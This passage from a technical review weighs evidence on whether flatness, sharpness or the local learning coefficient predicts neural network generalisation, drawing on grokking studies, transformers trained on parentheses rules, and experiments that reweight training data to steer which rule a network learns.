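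Both studies also address a broader question than this report does. Changing the width, depth or data changes the training loss, so networks that differ in any of these are not minima of the same loss. Networks that differ only in learning rate or batch size do share a training loss, but these are the hyperparameters most closely tied to sharpness.

### A limit on all such measures

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that a bound cannot be uniformly tight if it uses only the training set, the trained network and the set of functions the network could represent. A uniformly tight bound stays close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every source of data. The result concerns bounds rather than trained networks, and it bears on question (a).

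A short argument shows why no bound can do this in an overparameterised setting, which they define as one where no algorithm can reliably learn every function that might be the true one:

1. Consider a learner that always returns the perfect fit with the lowest bound.
2. The true function is also a perfect fit, so the learner's bound is no higher than the true function's.
3. No algorithm succeeds in every case, so for some true functions this learner has a high error. A valid bound on the learner must then be high, and the true function's bound must be at least as high.
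4. Another learner might return the true function itself. It would make no errors, but the bound would still be high.

By the same reasoning, if a measure always gave its lowest value to the perfect fit with the lowest error on new data, one could learn every function by picking that fit, which is impossible here. So every measure of this kind must rank some solutions wrongly for some target functions.

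The quantitative version uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. If this dimension is at least twice the number of training examples, no estimate of the error can be reliably accurate to much better than 12.5 percentage points, and this limit applies to at least 49% of combinations of algorithm and data source. Networks can easily meet this condition. Zhang and colleagues constructed a type of two-layer network that, with 202,352 weights, can fit any labels on 100,000 images of the size they used for CIFAR-10, twice the number in that dataset's training set.

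A measure that also takes the learning algorithm into account can do better, but it still has limits. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns a rich enough set of functions, no bound for that algorithm is tight for every source of data. They conclude that useful bounds need assumptions about the data, the algorithm or both. Their result does not rule out a measure that works for SGD on natural images, the case that experiments test.

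### Small changes in training

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, tested whether generalisation measures stay stable when test error does. They trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate. They let training continue instead of stopping at a common loss, so the losses were not matched.

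The path norm differed by orders of magnitude between three training setups, although test error hardly changed. With SGD, the norm was about 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as examples were added. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1, and its trend changed direction as the training set grew. With Adam at a tenth of that rate, it started between 100,000 and a million, then fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. In another comparison, the same tenfold change in learning rate reversed the relationship between the path norm and the share of wrong labels. The rescaling of layers that Dinh and colleagues described does not affect the path norm, so it cannot explain this instability.

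Zhang and Louis suggest that different optimisers favour different solutions, and that a norm can respond differently in each case. They had found a simpler example in linear regression. If training selects the perfect fit that minimises the sum of |w|^p, then as examples are added, the solution's norm based on |w|^r levels off when r is above 2(p − 1) but keeps changing in one direction when r is below it. The norm with r = 1.5 therefore keeps changing when p = 2 but levels off when p = 1.5.

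They also show that training can reach the kind of rescaled weights that Dinh's objection involves. Many networks normalise the outputs of their layers, so multiplying a layer's weights by a constant does not change the network's answers. Zhang and Louis prove that, for such networks, every run with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay can be matched by another run, with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitable schedule of weight decay, that computes the same function at every step. Measures that depend on the size of the weights can grow by orders of magnitude in the second run while the test error remains the same. Few engineers would use that schedule, but it produces the rescaled weights without anyone altering them by hand.

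A PAC-Bayes measure of average-case sharpness was less sensitive to the optimiser, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 despite their clearly different test errors. A bound based on the marginal likelihood ranked the three datasets correctly by test error and also tracked the improvement from more data. This bound depends on the probability that random weights fit the training set, which is the same for every network with that architecture and training set. It can therefore predict which dataset will be hard, but not which of two solutions that fit the training set equally well will generalise better.

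The LLC has not been tested in a comparable way. The comparisons by Jiang and Dziugaite predate the 2023 method for estimating it in large networks, and the experiments by Furman and Lau tested the estimates themselves, not whether they correctly rank networks by test error.

### Sharpness in larger networks

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to transformers and much larger datasets in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They considered a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error rise together, and a weaker one, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too.

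Their main measure is the most that the loss on batches of 256 training examples can rise when each weight may change by a small fraction of its own size, 0.2% in most experiments. Rescaling the layers does not change this measure. They also computed a version that divides a network's output scores by their spread, so that a network does not look flat merely because its scores are large. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, and so the same loss landscape.

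| Networks | What varied | τ with error on the training source | τ with error on a changed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate | Near zero or negative | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image and text model, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training time, weight decay, augmentation and others | No useful prediction | Consistently negative |
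| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI | Random seed only | At most 0.04 | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM radius, augmentation, mixing of images | 0.30 and −0.36 for two versions of the measure | No clear trend |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | As above | −0.68 without the correction for scores | No clear trend |

The ImageNet networks had not necessarily reached a training error near zero, and their losses were not matched, so the results provide little evidence about networks with exactly equal training loss. The networks' test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The corrected measure split them into two clusters, depending on whether they were trained with dropout or a similar method, but neither cluster was consistently better on test images.

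The CIFAR-10 experiment comes closer to question (a). Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 networks of each type and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and image mixing, sharper networks had clearly higher test errors. This relationship did not hold when they compared all the ResNets together, as in the four-network example above. Transformers did not show a strong positive relationship even within these groups, and some had the same test error despite a tenfold difference in sharpness. The researchers tried 12 definitions of sharpness and several perturbation sizes without finding support for either hypothesis.

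This does not contradict Vardhan and colleagues' theorem about the flattest possible solutions, because the flattest of 200 trained transformers may be much less flat than those.

### Sharpness as a trace of the learning rate

Andriushchenko and colleagues propose that sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate. In both types of CIFAR-10 network, higher learning rates went with lower sharpness, especially when the other training choices were the same. Such a link is plausible because the learning rate limits curvature, although that limit applies to raw curvature and their measure is relative to the weights.

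A high learning rate can help or harm depending on the task. It often improves a ResNet trained from a random start, so flatter networks do better there. In fine-tuning, it moves the weights further from a model that has already learned useful features from much more data. This fits the CLIP results, where networks fine-tuned with higher learning rates had lower sharpness but higher errors on changed data, such as artistic renderings, sketches and unusually difficult photographs. The loss of CLIP's original features could explain these errors without any harm from flatness.

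Batch size, momentum and weight decay also affect the amount of noise in SGD. A study that varies all three may therefore mainly be varying this noise, even if it appears to test sharpness under several independent conditions.

The best sharpness measure can also depend on the task, even in a model simple enough to analyse. Andriushchenko and colleagues study a linear model in which each input's coefficient is the product of two weights. They show that, under a suitable relative measure, average-case sharpness is the sum of the absolute coefficients and worst-case sharpness is the largest absolute coefficient. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), which use a single input, have a sum of 1 and a maximum of 1, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which spread the weight evenly, have a sum of 2 and a maximum of 0.5. Average-case sharpness is therefore lower for the first set, and worst-case sharpness is lower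 for the second. This makes average-case sharpness the better guide when the correct answer depends on few inputs, and worst-case sharpness the better guide when it depends on many.

The derivation assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal scale, which would leave only one set of coefficients with zero loss. The researchers therefore also trained 200 such models to the same loss, 0.00001, on a task that many sets of coefficients fit perfectly and in which 90% of the true coefficients were zero. The average measure ranked these models well, with a τ of about 0.8, but the worst-case measure could rank them in the opposite order.

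### Sharper networks that do better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* that standard ways of improving a network often led to sharper minima. They trained ResNets, other convolutional networks and vision transformers with and without weight decay, augmentation and SAM. Each condition used the same ten sets of starting weights and the same order of examples. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 follow, with training accuracy calculated from test accuracy and the gap between the two. A higher value of either sharpness measure means a sharper minimum, even for the measure called relative flatness.

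| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 72.0% | 58.6% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 58.6% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 67.1% | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99% | 88.6% | 68.8% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
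| Augmentation and SAM | 98% | 90.8% | 71.4% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The comparison between plain training and SAM is the most useful because both fit the training set almost perfectly. In all ten pairs, the SAM network was sharper and more accurate on test images, although SAM is designed to find flat minima. Weight decay alone also made the networks sharper but had almost no effect on accuracy, so sharpness alone does not explain SAM's higher accuracy.

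However, the networks were trained for the same number of passes through the data, not to the same loss, and two networks with 100% training accuracy can still differ greatly in loss. Both measures approach zero as the probabilities a network gives to the correct training labels approach 1. The Fisher–Rao norm depends on how much the loss changes when all the weights grow in proportion, and the loss changes very little once every probability is near 0 or 1. The plain networks may therefore look flat because they are overconfident. Stopping all the networks at a cross-entropy of 0.01, as Jiang and colleagues did, would test this explanation.

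The result also does not hold in every setting. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes, SAM raised the accuracy of plain networks from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered both of the measures the researchers could compute. Augmented networks reached only about 71% training accuracy there, so they were not tied with the plain ones. Deng and Pang found lower top Hessian eigenvalues when they increased SAM's radius, so whether SAM flattens a minimum depends partly on the measure.

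Mason-Williams and colleagues think sharpness reflects the function a network has to learn. In a smaller experiment, they trained 100 networks to separate points on an inner circle from points on an outer one, then repeated this with the circles closer together. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap between the circles narrowed. Networks trained on random labels also reached sharp minima, but their test accuracy was poor. So a sharp minimum can come from memorised labels or from a correct boundary between classes that lie close together. However, the circle networks solved different tasks, so comparing them does not show which of two solutions to the same task is better.

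### Changed sources

Cha and colleagues (2021) make the clearest claim that flatness helps networks generalise to data from new sources. According to Mason-Williams and colleagues, that paper argues that its weight-averaging method, SWAD, generalises better because it finds flatter minima, and supports this with pictures of the loss landscape. Such pictures show the loss along only two directions. Mason-Williams and colleagues made similar pictures of their own networks and often saw broader minima after regularisation, even though numerical measures of sharpness had risen. A picture of a wide basin is therefore weak evidence that flatness caused an improvement.

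Their own tests on images corrupted by noise, blurring or other damage also give no clear evidence against flatness. Accuracy on these images rose from 58.6% in the flattest condition to 71.4% in the sharpest, but accuracy on ordinary test images rose more, from 72.0% to 90.8%. Because the networks did not perform equally well on the training source, the gain on corrupted images does not separate question (a) from question (b).

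The new data can also come from a region of a physical system that nobody has observed. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, studied networks that learn the rules by which a system changes over time. Many systems have several stable patterns of behaviour, each reached from its own region of starting states. For example, if x changes at a rate of x − x³, it settles at 1 from any positive start and at −1 from any negative start. A model that instead uses the rate x + x³ for negative x fits every positive start perfectly, but its prediction from −0.5 falls towards minus infinity.

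Göring and colleagues prove that if a model misses one of the stable patterns, its error over the unobserved part of the system is proportional to the volume of the region that leads to that pattern. They also prove that general-purpose networks cannot in general learn how unobserved regions behave without suitable built-in assumptions about the system. This is a case of question (b) in which models tie exactly on the training source, so the two-worlds argument applies to any measure based on data from positive starts.

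### Language models

Some recent work on language models adds flatness to the training objective and tests whether this improves results. *EFlat-LoRA* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts SAM to LoRA, a common and efficient way of fine-tuning a large model. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix fixed and learns a correction that is the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A. If SAM is applied to both at once, the two perturbations multiply each other and no longer match the worst perturbation of the full matrix. EFlat-LoRA estimates that worst perturbation and transfers it to B alone. It also reuses a running average of earlier perturbations, so each step needs one gradient computation instead of SAM's two.

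On GLUE, a set of language tasks, the method beat ordinary LoRA by an average of 1.0 point and full fine-tuning by 0.5 points when used with RoBERTa-large. A model that handles both images and text gained 1.5 and 1.0 points on two question-answering datasets. Deng and colleagues conclude that sharpness is closely related to how well LoRA generalises. These results bear on question (a), but they compare training methods and do not isolate the effect of flatness at a fixed training loss. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM could improve accuracy while making networks sharper, and report that regularisation can do the same in language tasks.

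The 50 BERT models that Andriushchenko and colleagues examined are a cleaner test. They were drawn at random from McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs, which all used the same hyperparameters, so neither the learning rate nor any other hyperparameter could produce a correlation. Their training losses were not matched exactly, but the models scored almost the same on MNLI and very differently on HANS, which is close to the situation in question (b).

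Sharpness did not identify the better models. Its τ with the error was at most 0.04 on MNLI and on the three parts of HANS that the researchers examined, and in some cases it was slightly negative. With 50 models and no true relationship, τ would still vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a strong relationship is very unlikely but a weak one is possible. The loss landscape may still contain useful information, since Juneja and colleagues found two basins among similar models.

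## Experiments with two known solutions

Some researchers use tasks with two known solutions that both fit the training data, and a separate test to identify which one a network has learned. They do this because ranking networks by test error does not show which functions they have learned.

### Grokking

On some tasks, a network reaches nearly 100% accuracy on its training data early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then abruptly improves on them. Researchers call this delayed switch from memorising to generalising "grokking". Power and colleagues (2022) described it in networks that learn modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 53, for example, 50 + 10 is 7.

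A network can memorise the answer to each training pair, or it can learn a method that works for every pair. Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed a one-layer transformer that had learned modular arithmetic and found that it used sines and cosines, which repeat as modular numbers do. With a modulus of 53, for example, there are only 2,809 pairs, so experimenters train on a random share of them and test on the rest. The test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so grokking falls under question (a).

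### Learning coefficients for modular addition

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) explain grokking as a move between two basins, which are regions of low loss around different minima. They argue that the generalising basin has a lower LLC than the memorising basin, so a Bayesian posterior favours the generalising solution.

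To calculate LLCs exactly, they use a network in which each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, squares it and passes the result to every output. For a modulus p, the network has 2p inputs, two of which equal 1 to mark the numbers to add, and p outputs, one for each possible answer. If K is the number of hidden units, the two formulas are as follows:

- **Memorising.** Early in training, the hidden weights stay near their random starting values and the output weights do the fitting. Each unit has p output weights, so at most pK directions affect the loss, and the LLC is at most ½pK. It is at least ½p(2p − 1) if K is above 2p − 1 and far below p².
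- **Generalising.** Later, all the weights change. Each unit has 2p input weights and p output weights, but doubling its input weights and dividing its output weights by four leaves the function unchanged. That removes one direction per unit, so the LLC is ½K(3p − 1), provided that no unit is redundant.

In the main experiment, p is 53 and K is 1,024. The formulas then give between 2,782.5 and 27,136 for the memorising solution, and 80,896 for the generalising one, but the explanation requires the generalising solution to have the lower value.

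Part of the mismatch comes from what the formulas count. The memorising formula treats the hidden weights as fixed, so it omits any effect of changing them. The generalising formula includes changes to the network's function on inputs that never occur in the task. Its count of 161,792 independent directions must be too high at this width, because the network produces only 148,877 numbers over all 2,809 possible inputs.

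Cullen and colleagues call the generalising formula a reference value and acknowledge that a trained network may use fewer distinct units. If it uses only K′ distinct units, the LLC becomes ½K′(3p − 1), which is below the memorising solution's upper limit when K′ is at most 343. So the formulas alone do not show that the generalising solution has the lower LLC.

Across several moduli p and widths K, the estimated LLC of the fully trained network rose linearly with both, as the formula ½K(3p − 1) implies. This does not confirm the formula, because the memorising limit, ½pK, is also linear in both. The size of the estimates cannot distinguish the two formulas either, because Cullen and colleagues found that changing the sampler's settings could change the estimate for a single network by orders of magnitude.

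### What happens to the coefficient during training

The better evidence for their explanation comes from estimating the LLC throughout training with the sampler's settings fixed. Cullen and colleagues trained the network from 100 random seeds on 40% of the pairs. On average, the estimated LLC rose to a peak while accuracy on the other pairs was still poor, then fell as that accuracy improved. The estimate used only training pairs, yet it closely tracked the validation loss. Growing confidence might explain such a fall in a classifier trained with the logistic loss, but it cannot here because the loss was the squared error.

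The trace of the Hessian behaved almost the same way as the LLC until the network had generalised, so up to that point flatness explains the switch as well as degeneracy does. Afterwards the LLC kept falling until it levelled off, while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while making the loss steeper in the directions that remained in use. Accuracy had stopped changing by then, so this difference does not show which measure is the better guide to generalisation.

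They also compared learning rates, measuring the severity of grokking by the average gap between training and validation accuracy over a run. Networks trained with higher learning rates grokked less severely and had lower peak LLCs. This is consistent with a preference for degenerate solutions, but also with the limit that large steps place on curvature.

### Preference and timing

In Watanabe's free energy, n·L + λ·log n, the preferred solution can change as the number of training examples n grows. During grokking the training set is fixed, so a Bayesian posterior gives the generalising region the same weight at the first step of training as at the last. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the LLC to rank the basins, and attribute the time of the switch to how the optimiser moves between them. Their theory does not predict how long the delay will be.

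Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict the delay before grokking by analogy with chemistry, where a reaction's duration can depend exponentially on an energy. The hypothesis was that the logarithm of the delay changes linearly with the difference in free energy between the memorising and the generalising network. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. A straight line fitted to their results sloped downwards but had a low R², so the difference in free energy accounted for little of the variation in the delay. Lakkapragada counts the downward slope as support for the hypothesis, although the formula as printed implies an upward slope if its temperature is positive.

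A second test, on 60 very small networks that pass through several stages of training, was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on how the stages were detected. The analogy may also use the wrong quantity. The speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, and two networks can differ greatly in free energy whether the barrier between them is high or low. Lakkapragada lists measuring such barriers as future work.

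Lakkapragada also mentions an unpublished trial on fitting a sine-based function, in which a wide ReLU network memorised the data and a linear model with sines and cosines as its inputs generalised. The memorising network had the lower LLC. The trial shows that a lower LLC need not go with better generalisation across architectures, but it does not compare two minima of one loss.

### Pushing training away from flat solutions

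Measurements during grokking cannot show whether flatness causes generalisation or merely appears alongside it. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025) used interventions to compare relative flatness with neural collapse, a state in which a network's internal representations of each class form tight, symmetrically arranged clusters. Both appeared at about the time networks began to generalise.

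Encouraging or preventing neural collapse made no difference to how well the networks generalised, but networks pushed away from flat solutions during training generalised late, even with architectures and datasets that do not usually show grokking. Han and colleagues also prove that, under classical assumptions, neural collapse leads to relative flatness, which would explain why the two appear together. They conclude that relative flatness may be necessary for generalisation.

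The intervention is better evidence than a correlation, and it counts strongly against neural collapse as a cause. The case for flatness is weaker, because a term that rewards sharpness competes with the training loss and so could delay learning whether or not flatness matters. The intervention also uses the measure that Opazo criticised, and Opazo's own runs did not settle the question.

### Two rules for parentheses

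In grokking, data from the training source eventually show which solution is better. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a task in which such data can never show it, so it is a case of question (b). They trained transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fit all the training data:

- Equal-Count accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses.
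- Nested also requires every closing parenthesis to have an earlier opening one to match.

Both rules can be defined with a running count that rises by one at each opening parenthesis and falls by one at each closing one. Equal-Count requires the count to end at zero, and Nested also requires it never to go below zero.

| String | Running count | Equal-Count | Nested | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
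| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | Accept | Accept | Training |
| `(()(` | 1, 2, 1, 2 | Reject | Reject | Training |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | Accept | Reject | Outside test only |

Li and colleagues used 200,000 training strings of up to 40 parentheses. Half of the strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. They left every string that satisfied only Equal-Count out of training and used 1,000 of these as the outside test. A network that learned Nested rejects all of them, and one that learned Equal-Count accepts them all.

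They trained 270 networks, varying the number of layers, the number of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions), the weight decay, the starting weights and the order of the data. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings from the training source, but their results on the outside test differed widely.

| Layers | Networks | Accepted every test string | Rejected at least 90% |
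|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Most of the deeper networks fell between these extremes, and only three networks in the whole set rejected every test string. Even so, the networks formed clusters around the two rules. A third cluster contained 18 one-layer networks, all trained without weight decay, that accepted exactly the test strings that began with an opening parenthesis. They could not have been using that rule on the training source, where it mislabels half of the invalid strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

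Neither rule was simpler for every architecture. Weight decay made one-layer and three-layer networks more likely to learn Equal-Count, but made two-layer networks more likely to learn Nested. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, all rejected more than 60% of the test strings. Any criterion that explains these results must therefore depend on the architecture. The LLC does, but to explain them it would have to rank the two rules differently in two-layer and three-layer networks.

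Changing only the random starting weights, or only the random order of the data, could also move the share of rejected test strings by more than 90 percentage points. Networks that learned Nested often settled on it long after they had reached 99% accuracy on the training source. This resembles grokking, except that held-out data from the training source would not reveal the change.

### Forecasting the rule from inside the network

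The training data did not determine which rule was right, but the trained networks contained clues to which one they had learned. An attention head gives each position in a string a weight. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose weights, measured at the end of the string, separated the positions where the running count was below zero from the others. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the training-source strings that contained both kinds of position.

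Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the test strings. Of all the networks that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head. This forecast used only strings from the training source, and it did much better than sharpness did on the 50 BERT models of Andriushchenko and colleagues. It forecasts which function a network computes, not which function is right, so it doesn't contradict the two-worlds argument. The researchers knew both rules in advance, so they knew what to look for.

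The heads did not always cause the behaviour that their presence predicted. When Li and colleagues replaced the attention weights with uniform ones, networks whose heads consistently picked out positions below zero rejected fewer test strings, as one would expect if those heads helped to apply Nested. Networks with a more common type of hierarchical head, whose preference depended on the last position, rejected more, so those heads had been working against the rule that their presence predicted. On data from the training source, the change lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points on average, so experiments on that data alone would have missed most of its effect.

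The same approach worked on English grammar, with 79 transformers that learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the same answer on every training sentence. But for "The dogs that can wait will bark", the hierarchical rule gives "Will the dogs that can wait bark?" and the linear rule gives "Can the dogs that wait will bark?"

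Here too the networks split into two clusters. Li and colleagues looked for an attention head that concentrated on the main auxiliary in training sentences. Of the networks that had one, 76% mostly followed the hierarchical rule on new kinds of sentence, and 85% of all the networks that did so had such a head. Disabling the heads hardly changed which rule the networks followed.

### Changing the data to change the rule

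*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) used the parentheses task to test whether the LLC influences which rule a network learns. Both rules fit the training data, so the posterior should favour the one with the lower LLC. An experimenter might raise the LLC of one solution relative to the other by changing how often certain strings occur, without adding any string on which the rules disagree.

Their method starts from the susceptibility of a solution to a training string. This is the rate at which the average excess loss of nearby parameters changes when that string receives slightly more weight. The LLC estimator multiplies the same average excess loss by a constant, so Wang and Murfet treat the susceptibility as a guide to how the string affects the LLC. They then derive the change in the data:

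1. Measure the susceptibility to each training string at a Nested solution and at an Equal-Count solution. This gives two lists of numbers, χN and χE.
2. To favour Nested, aim to lower the average excess loss at Nested by a small amount ε and raise it at Equal-Count by ε.
3. Many changes in the weights of the strings would do this. Choose the one with the smallest sum of squares.
4. If the two lists are at right angles and have the same sum of squares, a, that choice changes the weight of each string by (ε/a)·(χE − χN).

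For example, suppose three strings have susceptibilities of 2, 1 and 0 at Nested and −1, 2 and 0 at Equal-Count. Both sums of squares are 5, so the weights change by −0.6ε, 0.2ε and 0. The effect at Nested is 2 × (−0.6ε) + 0.2ε, or −ε. At Equal-Count it is 0.6ε + 0.4ε, or ε, as intended. The formula needs corrections if the two lists of susceptibilities are not at right angles or their sums of squares differ. Wang and Murfet still use the gap between the susceptibilities as an approximate guide.

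They measured susceptibilities to 1,024 training strings in 30 of the networks that Li's group had trained, and compared the three that rejected the most test strings with the three that rejected the fewest. Two kinds of string stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings, such as `(())))`, are valid except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. They had high susceptibility at Nested, so adding them should favour Equal-Count.
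- "Almost equal" strings, such as `)))(()`, have two too many parentheses of one kind, and their running count spends at least as many steps below zero as above. They had high susceptibility at Equal-Count, so adding them should favour Nested.

Wang and Murfet left out some valid strings that were slightly more extreme than the "almost equal" ones because they found no clear pattern in them, so the new data follow the derivation only loosely.

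They made two modified training sets by replacing some of the 100,000 invalid strings with generated strings of one kind. Both rules reject every added string. They then estimated the LLCs of 15 of the existing networks on each training set and trained 100 new networks on each.

| Training data | Strings added | Invalid strings removed | LLC at Nested | LLC at Equal-Count | Average share of test strings rejected |
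|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | – | – | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | 18,300, twice each | 36,600 | Rose substantially | Barely changed | 0.004 |
| Almost Equal | 19,000, four times each | 67,100 | Fell most | Fell less | 0.497 |

As intended, the "almost nested" strings raised the LLC at Nested and left it nearly unchanged at Equal-Count. All 100 new networks learned Equal-Count. With the original data, most had learned Equal-Count but some had learned Nested.

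The effect of the "almost equal" strings was smaller. The rise from 0.310 to 0.497 is at least 2.7 standard errors if the 100 runs are independent, but they may not be, because they shared ten seeds and ten data orders. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to how rare each type of string is. Among 100,000 random strings, about 500 are almost nested and about 3,700 almost equal, so the intervention with almost nested strings changed the mix by a much larger factor.

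### The intervention that worked by another route

The "almost equal" strings were meant to raise the LLC at Equal-Count. Instead, the LLC fell at both solutions, and it fell further at Nested. The difference between the two LLCs still moved in favour of Nested, and the retrained networks also shifted towards Nested. Wang and Murfet write that they had "inadvertently made them easy for Nested" instead of hard for Equal-Count. They suggest that the derivation failed because it assumes tiny changes in the data, whereas they had replaced about two thirds of the invalid strings.

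The definition of susceptibility may be another reason. Susceptibility measures how the spread of nearby parameters changes using the original loss, while the LLC on the new data uses the new loss. Suppose the added strings change the loss from w² to 2w². The posterior narrows and the average of w² halves, which looks like a fall in complexity. But the average of 2w² over the narrower posterior equals the old average of w², so the LLC is ½ before and after. A large susceptibility therefore need not mean a large change in the LLC, even for tiny changes in the data.

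This failure weakens the claim that susceptibilities can be used to design training data. It weakens the claim about LLCs less, because in both interventions the networks moved towards the rule whose LLC had fallen relative to the other's.

However, the results on the original data do not look like a posterior that has settled on one solution. With 200,000 distinct training strings, an LLC lower by 1 would multiply the posterior odds by 200,000, ignoring constants. For odds of two to one, the gap would have to be less than 0.06. The two LLCs could be that close, or the constants could offset a larger gap. Alternatively, each run may stay in whichever basin it reaches first. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between SGD and the posterior is still a hypothesis, and present their results as further evidence for it.

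### Other ways the added strings could act

The added strings also changed what the networks had to learn, which could explain the results without the LLC. `(())))` and `)))(()` both contain two opening and four closing parentheses, so a network that only counts parentheses treats them identically. A network that detects where the running count is below zero easily distinguishes them, because this happens at only the last two positions of `(())))` but at all six positions of `)))(()`.

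In the Almost Equal data, a running count below zero is therefore an obvious sign that a string is invalid, so a network can lower its loss quickly by learning to detect it. In the Almost Nested data this sign is much weaker, but the total count still helps identify invalid strings. Gradient descent might learn whichever feature lowers the loss sooner, which would move both groups of networks in the observed directions. It would also explain why the "almost equal" strings were easy for Nested. The LLC could then have changed because of the same difference in difficulty, without influencing which rule the networks learned.

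The change may also have broken the tie between the solutions. The networks applied their rules only approximately, and the three best examples of Nested rejected about 91% of the test strings. Almost nested strings make up only about 0.25% of the original data, so a network could wrongly accept all of them and still be 99.75% accurate. In the Almost Nested data they make up about 18%, and the same network would be only about 82% accurate. If the approximate versions of Nested made more errors on these strings than the approximate versions of Equal-Count did, the ordinary training loss would favour Equal-Count, whatever the two LLCs were.

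Other features of the data also changed. Repeating the added strings reduced the variety of invalid examples. In the Almost Equal data, Wang and Murfet added 76,000 copies and removed 67,100 strings, so invalid strings became about 52% of the total. That imbalance could make networks slightly more likely to reject unfamiliar strings, which would count as learning Nested in the outside test.

The same ambiguity affects Wang and Murfet's experiment on a language model with three million parameters. Transformers often develop an induction circuit, which uses an earlier occurrence of a word to predict what comes next. After "the cat" has appeared once, the circuit makes "cat" more likely the next time "the" appears. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find tokens that complete such repeated patterns. When they gave these tokens no weight in training, the circuit almost entirely failed to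 form. When they gave them four times the usual weight, it formed earlier, and often with three copying attention heads instead of one or two. The theory predicted these results, but one could also predict them by assuming that a network learns a pattern better with more training on it.

Even if the geometry of the loss decides which rule a network learns, the parentheses experiment hardly separates degeneracy from flatness. Wang and Murfet estimated the LLCs with a strong localising term (γ = 500, nβ = 100), so for a quadratic loss the estimate is roughly half the sum of h/(h + 5) over the Hessian eigenvalues h. A direction with a curvature of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the true LLC but only 0.045 to this estimate. If most of the curvatures are far below 5, the estimate is close to a tenth of the Hessian trace, which is a measure of flatness.

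## Tests that would tell the criteria apart

A fair test needs two solutions that fit the training data equally well but that the criteria rank differently. The valley and the bowl from the discussion of degeneracy are such a pair. Their training losses are 100u² and 0.01(u² + v²), with u and v between −1 and 1. Suppose both are regions of one network's parameter space, and the network applies a different rule in each.

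| View | Solution it favours | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Flatness | The bowl, whose largest curvature is 0.02 (valley: 200) | The valley generalises better |
| LLC | The valley, with enough data, because its LLC is 1/2 (bowl: 1) | With 100 million examples, training still ends mostly in the bowl |
| Description length | The bowl for 10,000 examples (7 bits to 10), the valley for 100 million (17 bits to 20) | The solution with the longer description generalises better |
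| Implicit bias | The bowl, at learning rates between 0.01 and 100 | Training settles in the valley at those rates |
| Underspecification | Neither, on data from a new source | A criterion fixed in advance is right much more than half the time across many real changes of source |

The description lengths assume a code based on volume. Each codeword's length is −log₂ of the fraction of the square where the loss is below 1/n, where n is the number of examples. A different code could reverse the order.

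With 10,000 examples, the pair is a poor test because curvature, code length, large learning rates and the posterior all favour the bowl. With 100 million examples, the posterior and code length favour the valley, while curvature and large learning rates still favour the bowl. Experimenters can look for similar disagreements in real networks by measuring many solutions and choosing pairs before checking how well any of them generalise.

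### Matching the fits

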